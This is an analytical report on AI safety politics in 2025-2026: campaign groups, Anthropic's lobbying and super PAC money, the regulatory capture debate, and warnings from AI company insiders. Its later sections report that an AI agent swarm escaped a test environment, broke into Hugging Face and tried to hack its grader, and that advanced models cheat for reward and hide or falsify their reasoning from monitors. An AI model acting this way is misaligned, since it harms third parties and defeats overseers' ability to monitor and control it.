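ControlAI's experience only partly supports Charbel-Raphael's view of Britain. Ordinary MPs can push a British government into acting, as the Big Ask showed, but that campaign had the signatures of nearly two-thirds of MPs, while ControlAI had the support of about 7% in May 2026. The decision on Sobel's bill was in practice up to ministers, who were hearing mostly from the industry. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and industry representatives from October 2024 to December 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one.

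The count suggests that ControlAI's strategy had a gap, at least until then, although meeting companies is part of a minister's job and the count doesn't show what anybody said. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office, but a new prime minister, Burnham, took over that summer. He gave his AI minister a place at cabinet meetings, which Berger welcomed, but his government still turned down the ban.

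A coalition of legislators survives a change of prime minister better than a friendship with an adviser does. ControlAI still had more than 125 supporters at the end of July. But legislators can lose their seats, especially if they all belong to one party. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the eight campaigns in the comparison, spent years building a group of more than 130 Conservative MPs and had 49 left after the 2024 election. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, and about half of those at Westminster sit in the Lords, where members don't need to win elections to keep their seats.

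## Anthropic's lobbying and the election money of 2026

Unlike ControlAI, CeSIA and the Center for AI Policy, which had small budgets and nothing to sell, Anthropic trains frontier models, sells access to them and asks governments to regulate them. It spent more on federal lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, and by July it had given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Critics think it wants rules that would hold back its competitors, while Anthropic says it is asking for more scrutiny of itself.

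### Federal lobbying

In the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic spent $360,000 on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $560,000. Anthropic's spending rose to $1.1 million in the last quarter, as it clashed with the Trump administration over AI regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

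The table gives federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Company | January to March | April to June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 13.1 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 | 6.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Meta spent nearly four times as much as Anthropic. In the second quarter Anthropic also overtook the chipmaker Nvidia, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. But Anthropic is a fairly small part of the technology lobby. Eleven of the largest technology and AI companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in those six months, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic's spending was equal to about 8% of that.

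Meta again spent the most on lobbying among Big Tech companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's combined figure of $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in that quarter is hard to compare with the table. POGO calls it a 23% increase on the second quarter, which implies an earlier total of about $6.1 million, but Stan's second-quarter amounts for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

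Only some of Anthropic's lobbying was about safety. In its first-quarter filing, Anthropic (2026) listed AI standards and legislation, but also military procurement, energy infrastructure, health care, children's online safety and the budgets of several federal agencies. It also listed export controls and "distillation", training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities cheaply. Limits on distillation may have security benefits, but they also protect Anthropic's product. The lobbying total therefore overstates what the company spends on arguing for safety rules.

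The filing lists seven lobbyists. The three new ones had all worked in government, one as President Biden's liaison to the Senate and another at the Defense Department. A group like the Center for AI Policy would have struggled to hire such people.

### Public First Action and the limits on Anthropic's money

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) non-profit with two super PACs, one for Democrats and one for Republicans, and planned to support candidates who favour AI safeguards.

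Public First Action, a non-profit, can spend money on lobbying and on advertisements about AI policy, or pass some of it to a super PAC. The super PAC has to name Public First Action as a donor, but Public First Action doesn't disclose its own donors. Anthropic's gifts are public because Anthropic announced them. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, said it had also received money from employees of OpenAI and Google.

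When it announced its second gift, Anthropic (2026) said both donations were exclusively for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Its February announcement had not mentioned this restriction, and the press, including Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), took the first gift to be election money. A spokesman for the group had confirmed the restriction to CNBC by early July.

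The restriction may have had little effect on how much the group could spend on elections. Suppose Public First Action has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $20 million of it on public education. Anthropic then gives $20 million for education alone. The group can move its own $20 million to elections and still obey Anthropic's terms. Extra spending on education also makes it easier to show that elections are not the group's main activity, as a 501(c)(4) must. Anthropic's gift would have added nothing to election spending only if the group had raised its education budget by the full amount, and outsiders can't check that.

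Anthropic may also have had a legal reason for the restriction, because federal law bars federal contractors from giving money to super PACs and Anthropic had sold its models to the Pentagon.

By the end of June, before the second gift, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had therefore supplied at most a quarter of the total.

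Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). In April the company set up an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it and can each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

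### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the rival network, started in August 2025, several months before Public First. It wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Others included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity.

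Adam Kovacevich, who founded the industry group Chamber of Progress, thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that without Anthropic's efforts he doubted "any of this would have happened necessarily". He may be overstating Anthropic's role, since many investors had their own reasons to oppose the laws. But if he's partly right, winning a law like SB 53 also provokes opposition in the next election.

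The two networks are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group wasn't against state laws and had supported New York's RAISE Act in its final, weaker form. Carson accepts that Congress could override state laws if it passed comprehensive federal rules. They mainly disagree about how strict those federal rules would have to be.

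### The race in New York's 12th district

The networks fought hardest over a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026. One candidate was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the law.

By 19 February a super PAC on that side had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the end of the race, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Rogelberg puts the total support for Bores from all super PACs that favoured AI safety at $19 million.

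Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. On election night Lasher told the AI companies he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

Bores's loss is weak evidence of whether AI money changes votes. He had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, had contributed $10 million in support of Lasher. With the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores, that made $18 million, so the two sides were nearly equal. Lasher was also the favourite.

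Kovacevich thinks both networks were mainly trying to influence other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that the industry would oppose them if they pushed for strict rules, and Public First wanted to show that they would have help. Bores's defeat may have frightened some legislators, but Leading the Future spent $8 million and the winner has the same AI policy as Bores. Public First spent about twice as much and did not get the congressman it wanted. Legislators could reasonably conclude that a candidate who supports AI safety can still win a Manhattan primary, but Public First had hoped to prove more than that.

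Calling the race a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI is only roughly accurate. Anthropic's terms did not allow Public First Action to spend the company's gift on Bores, and OpenAI's main link to the other side was its president's personal donations. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

Democrats did very well in the midterms on 3 November, and most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost. The table lists some contested races in which AI groups spent money, and most of its figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran an advertisement warning against left-wing politicians who want to regulate AI.

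| Group | Candidate it helped | Party | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | Republican | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Lost |
| Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina 1st district | Republican | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Public First | Rhett Marques, Alabama 2nd district | Republican | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
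| Public First | Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Senate | Republican | $263,000, in the primary | Won |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Colorado 8th district | Democrat | $600,000, against his opponent | Won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Mike Rogers, Michigan Senate | Republican | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Susan Collins, Maine Senate | Republican | $810,000 | Lost |
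| Alliance for a Better Future | Ashley Hinson, Iowa Senate | Republican | $171,000 | Lost |

Public First did better than Leading the Future in these races, but there are too few races to show that its message was more popular. Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, and Public First's clearest success was helping a Democrat. The network that supported fewer Republicans in close races would have looked better that night regardless of its message on AI.

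In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against Buckhout. The Democrat she was challenging kept his seat, but it's hard to know how much the group helped him because his party did well almost everywhere.

Local anger about data centres also hurt some candidates. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. In South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won a race that Stan describes as the AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election. This anger is not the same as support for AI safety laws, because a voter may object to a data centre over electricity bills or noise and have no opinion on whether developers should test their models for dangerous abilities.

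Surveys before the election suggest that AI decided few votes, although many voters disliked it. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance more than any other of the 39 issues, but it still ranked only 29th. In a March poll by NBC News, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

### Why win rates and spending totals mislead

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and its only loss was with Bores. A super PAC can achieve a record this strong by giving money to candidates who would have won anyway.

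A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI networks modelled themselves, claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), the writer Molly White separated the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. The 56% win rate in the races that were in doubt is a much better guide to what the money achieved, although strong candidates and a good year for one party could affect it too.

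The AI networks also moved towards safe seats. As of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres. Another explanation is that the networks wanted grateful allies in Congress and thought safe winners were good value. That might work, but a win rate can't show whether it did. These members' votes on AI bills in the new Congress will be better evidence.

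Published spending totals differ because they measure different things:

- CNBC counted at least $44 million that the two main networks had spent on candidates by the end of June.
- Rogelberg gives more than $50 million by late June, including nearly $28 million from groups that favour AI safety, because the count includes super PACs outside the two networks.
- Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including those held after June.
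- Stan cites a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats by early November.
- White's $250 million adds cryptocurrency money, which made up about $170 million of it.

The $250 million total is the easiest figure to misuse. White found that in the 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning, crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing-side spending came from the crypto industry in a single Ohio race, so readers can learn almost nothing about AI groups from these figures.

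Fundraising totals cause a similar problem. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June and then about $10 million on the general election, and it finished the elections with just over $20 million. About $70 million of the announced total is not covered by these figures. Announced totals can include pledges, and a political network also pays for staff, polling and advertising that doesn't name a candidate.

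### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly to blame for a rush of state laws that was damaging start-ups. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes a simpler version of the charge from James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat who has helped negotiate cybersecurity agreements: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

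The economic argument is that many of the costs of obeying a rule are fixed, so they burden smaller companies more. If safety tests, audits and lawyers cost every developer $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales but 0.1% for one with $10 billion. The larger company gains an advantage, and may come out ahead if the rule keeps a rival from growing. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. On this view, Anthropic could sincerely believe its warnings and still end up with rules that protect it.

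Scholars of AI policy have worried more about the opposite result. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mostly worried that companies would get weak rules or none, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. The worry about weak or absent rules fits Leading the Future better than Anthropic. The worry about emphasis could apply to Anthropic if its focus on catastrophe left officials with less time for copyright or workers' rights.

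Anthropic has two main replies. When it announced the February donation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that good AI governance meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Amodei had already answered Sacks in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing from harming them.

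The exemption for smaller companies is a good answer to Sacks's claim about start-ups, because few start-ups come close to SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. It is a weaker answer to Lewis, because Anthropic's serious competitors are not start-ups. A company that has just passed the threshold would still have a heavier burden relative to its size than Anthropic. The point about customers has a similar weakness. Most start-ups that buy Anthropic's models don't train frontier models of their own, so a rule could leave all of them unaffected and still hurt a new competitor.

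### How to tell capture from concern about safety

Under either explanation, Anthropic would support some regulation, so its support for SB 53 doesn't distinguish between them. The law requires little beyond what Anthropic was already doing. A better test is whether the company supports rules that would cost it at least as much as they would cost its rivals.

By that standard, Anthropic's position in July 2026 counts in its favour. It wrote that transparency was no longer enough, and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that broke the rules, and slow or block the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. A government with that power could stop Anthropic's next model as easily as OpenAI's. A company interested only in burdening competitors would more likely ask governments to require paperwork it already does.

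But it is easier to make a general statement than to support a particular bill. In 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened SB 1047's power to prevent harm. It may have changed its mind as models became more dangerous, but it had also become a much larger company that could more easily afford to comply with strict rules. The Senate draft of September 2026, which would let the federal government block unsafe models, offers a more direct test. If Anthropic lobbies to keep that power in the bill, including when one of its own models is close to the limit, the capture theory will look much weaker, but if it asks for exceptions that favour its own products, critics will have a strong case.

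Anthropic's support for export controls is weaker evidence of its motives. The company wants tighter controls on advanced chips and action against distillation, and cites national security. Both policies would also hold back Chinese competitors, so a company motivated by either security or commercial advantage would support them.

Legislators can judge a proposed rule without settling Anthropic's motive. They can ask whom the rule covers, what it costs a company just above the threshold, and whether it would be worth having if Anthropic had never mentioned it. A company's motive doesn't determine whether the rule it proposes is good or whether that rule would entrench the company.

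### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the clearest example of how a public stand can harm an AI company. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses that its acceptable use policy prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei argued that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that the law already set the limits and a contractor should not decide how the military could use what it had bought. Trump administration officials also called Anthropic "woke", according to Axios.

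In late February 2026 Amodei publicly refused to give way. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. It could lose even more business because of the label, which could also stop other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

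Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a similar designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic was therefore protected in its dealings with most of the government but not with the Pentagon. The two sides were still in court later that month.

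Meanwhile, Anthropic lobbied Congress about the dispute. Its first-quarter filing lists the Pentagon's acceptable use policy among the topics it raised in connection with the annual defence bill. Anthropic could afford a public fight, lawsuits and a lobbying campaign at the same time, which very few safety organisations could.

The dispute is also some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted to write its own rules would need friendly officials, and Anthropic gave up a good deal of their goodwill over limits that brought it no obvious advantage over competitors. The refusal may have won it some admirers among customers and staff, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic acted on principle alone.

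In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios reported that Anthropic's models went offline and it had to negotiate with the government. OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's business, also faced government delays to its latest model, so officials may have become more worried about what the new models could do, rather than further punishing Anthropic for its stand against the Pentagon.

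## Warnings from inside the AI companies, July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, staff at the largest AI companies, and then their leaders, publicly warned that they could lose control of their own models. They had better evidence than the letter-writers of 2023, because some of the models had already escaped from tests.

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, a swarm of its AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. METR, an independent evaluator, later investigated the incident. OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are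 begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

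Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. They argued that if AI systems take over much of the work of designing better AI systems, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Nobody can predict how large the acceleration will be, so the signatories said only that the world might need more time.

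A company or country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. A slowdown would therefore have to include all the leading developers, and each would want proof that the others were complying. They might need, for example, a reliable way to detect large training runs that competitors keep secret. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools for this. Building them would take time, so a government that waited until it needed them would probably be too late.

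Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and now works at Anthropic, signed too. Both companies endorsed the statement, which made signing much safer than it had been in 2024, when all four signers of the "Right to Warn" letter who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The long list of signatories is good evidence that many insiders were worried, but few of them risked much by signing.

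The request also put no short-term constraints on the companies, which could endorse it and keep training at full speed until somebody had built the tools and a government was ready to use them. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. That was sensible, since the statement asked for help from an administration that had mostly opposed AI regulation.

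### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

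Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He was criticising Anthropic's main justification for building frontier models.

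The Associated Press reported within two days that 100 million people had seen the posts. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the total at 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Views include people who scrolled past, but very few warnings about AI have reached an audience close to that size.

Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). He gave up equity he would have earned by staying quiet until then, whereas OpenAI had threatened Daniel Kokotajlo with the loss of equity he had already earned. When Coxon left, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Many headlines called him a whistleblower, though his posts were mainly a public warning.

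Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

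Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align the models, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure is more alarming than the comparison suggests, because it covers only ten years and the survey questions had no deadline. His estimate is a personal judgement, and he did not publish a calculation behind it.

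The company hardly disputed Coxon's warning, whereas after earlier resignations outsiders usually had to decide whether to believe the former employee or the company. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo, but Coxon wanted a pause and Amodei wanted to keep building, but more carefully.

### The executives' calls for a slower pace

Some executives had begun to sound alarmed before Coxon resigned. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

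In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He accepted that it had done little damage, but argued that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions could do a great deal. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

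His plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

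Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He said models were then too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models do show the behaviour researchers need to understand, so an extra year or two would now be very useful. Supporters of the 2023 letter could answer that governments might have used those three years to build the tools AI staff were now asking for.

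Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei that weekend, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Later in September he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with theirs, also called for more government oversight.

### Trump's "hoax" posts and the White House accord

Donald Trump responded on 14 September in a series of posts, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and saying a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres was helping China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, as reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

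Trump's question is a good one, but it supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. If the rules would ruin the companies, their leaders have a strong reason not to ask for them, and the simplest explanation is that they are asking because they are frightened.

His adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts suggested instead that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season and to competition from open-source AI, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Anthropic was spending money on politics that year. But OpenAI seems unlikely to have joined a plot against the administration, since its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump committee in 2025.

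The administration also objected on strategic grounds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The July signatories described the same competitive problem, but saw it as a reason to build tools for a joint slowdown.

On 29 September, two weeks after the posts, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team test whether the monitoring works, pay an independent outside auditor to assess it, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of fixing any problems.

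The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though he was also considering a ten-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord was still a large shift for Trump, who had just called the danger a hoax. It covers testing and oversight, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

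### Fears about unreleased models

In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said these models had proved "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests".

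Mills's sources described two technical problems. Developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to win the reward. Developers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some of the sources thought researchers could fix this, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

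In their replies, the companies disputed little of this. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but the sources were anonymous and Axios published no test results. "Many employees" could also mean a few dozen or several hundred, at companies with thousands of staff. There is better public evidence that the unreleased models are extremely capable. One of them proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

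### Altman and Brockman's limits, and Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

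They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Its advantage is that it is a single number companies can compare. But rewarding a model for successful hacking could make it much more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity might need very different safeguards.

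Altman and Brockman said that the first limit on AI should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If Mills's sources are right about models hiding their reasoning, OpenAI may already be close to that limit.

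Earlier the same day, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, provide for embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI self-improvement, and create a way to pace frontier AI development as a whole. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

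Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had adopted less than a quarter of the shortest wait it was recommending for everyone. This is consistent with the July statement's argument, since a company that waits three months by itself may fall behind its competitors, but it also shows that little can be expected from voluntary restraint.

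Some safety researchers wanted far more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

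### Whether to believe a company that warns about its own product

People usually believe an admission more readily when it hurts the person making it. A food company that says its own product is poisonous is probably telling the truth. AI companies are a harder case, because a warning that their product is dangerously powerful may also attract investors.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose you think there's a 50% chance that a company's leaders believe their product is dangerous, and that leaders would warn the public 80% of the time if they believed it and 10% of the time if they didn't. After a warning, you should be 89% confident that they believe it. But if warnings help to sell shares, so that even unconcerned leaders would issue one 60% of the time, your confidence should rise only to 57%, and leaders who are sincere can still be wrong about the danger.

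The companies did have shares to sell. Anthropic filed confidentially in June for a public offering and went public in November. OpenAI was preparing its own offering, reportedly at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. The companies also kept building new models. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, it had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

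*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 27 September carried by ABC News, includes criticism from experts, analysts and former government evaluators, who said the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. On this account, Coxon wanted a pause, but the companies used his resignation to advertise their safety work and present themselves as the market's cautious leaders just before they needed new capital.

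Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction distracts from existing dangers, and pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The report also lists surveillance, the environmental cost of data centres and uncontrolled hacking among the neglected subjects. Hacking doesn't belong on that list, because the Hugging Face break-in was one of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down. The point about military use is stronger, at least for OpenAI, which had taken the Pentagon's business after Anthropic refused its terms.

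Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That record makes it less likely that the company invented its concern for the share sale. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The pause is better evidence of concern than a statement would be, because OpenAI gave something up.

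OpenAI's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its warnings. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. Bores had reason to resent the company, since a super PAC that Brockman helped to fund had spent millions against him. But Brockman's conduct supports the complaint, because he paid for a campaign against strict AI rules and then co-wrote a proposal for limits on superintelligence.

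Investors' reactions are inconclusive. Stocks slipped on 14 September, the first day of trading after Amodei's first essay, because a slower build-out would mean less demand for chips and data centres. On 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the second essay, although the company had just announced a delay that Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but shareholders do not seem to have considered the delay a serious loss.

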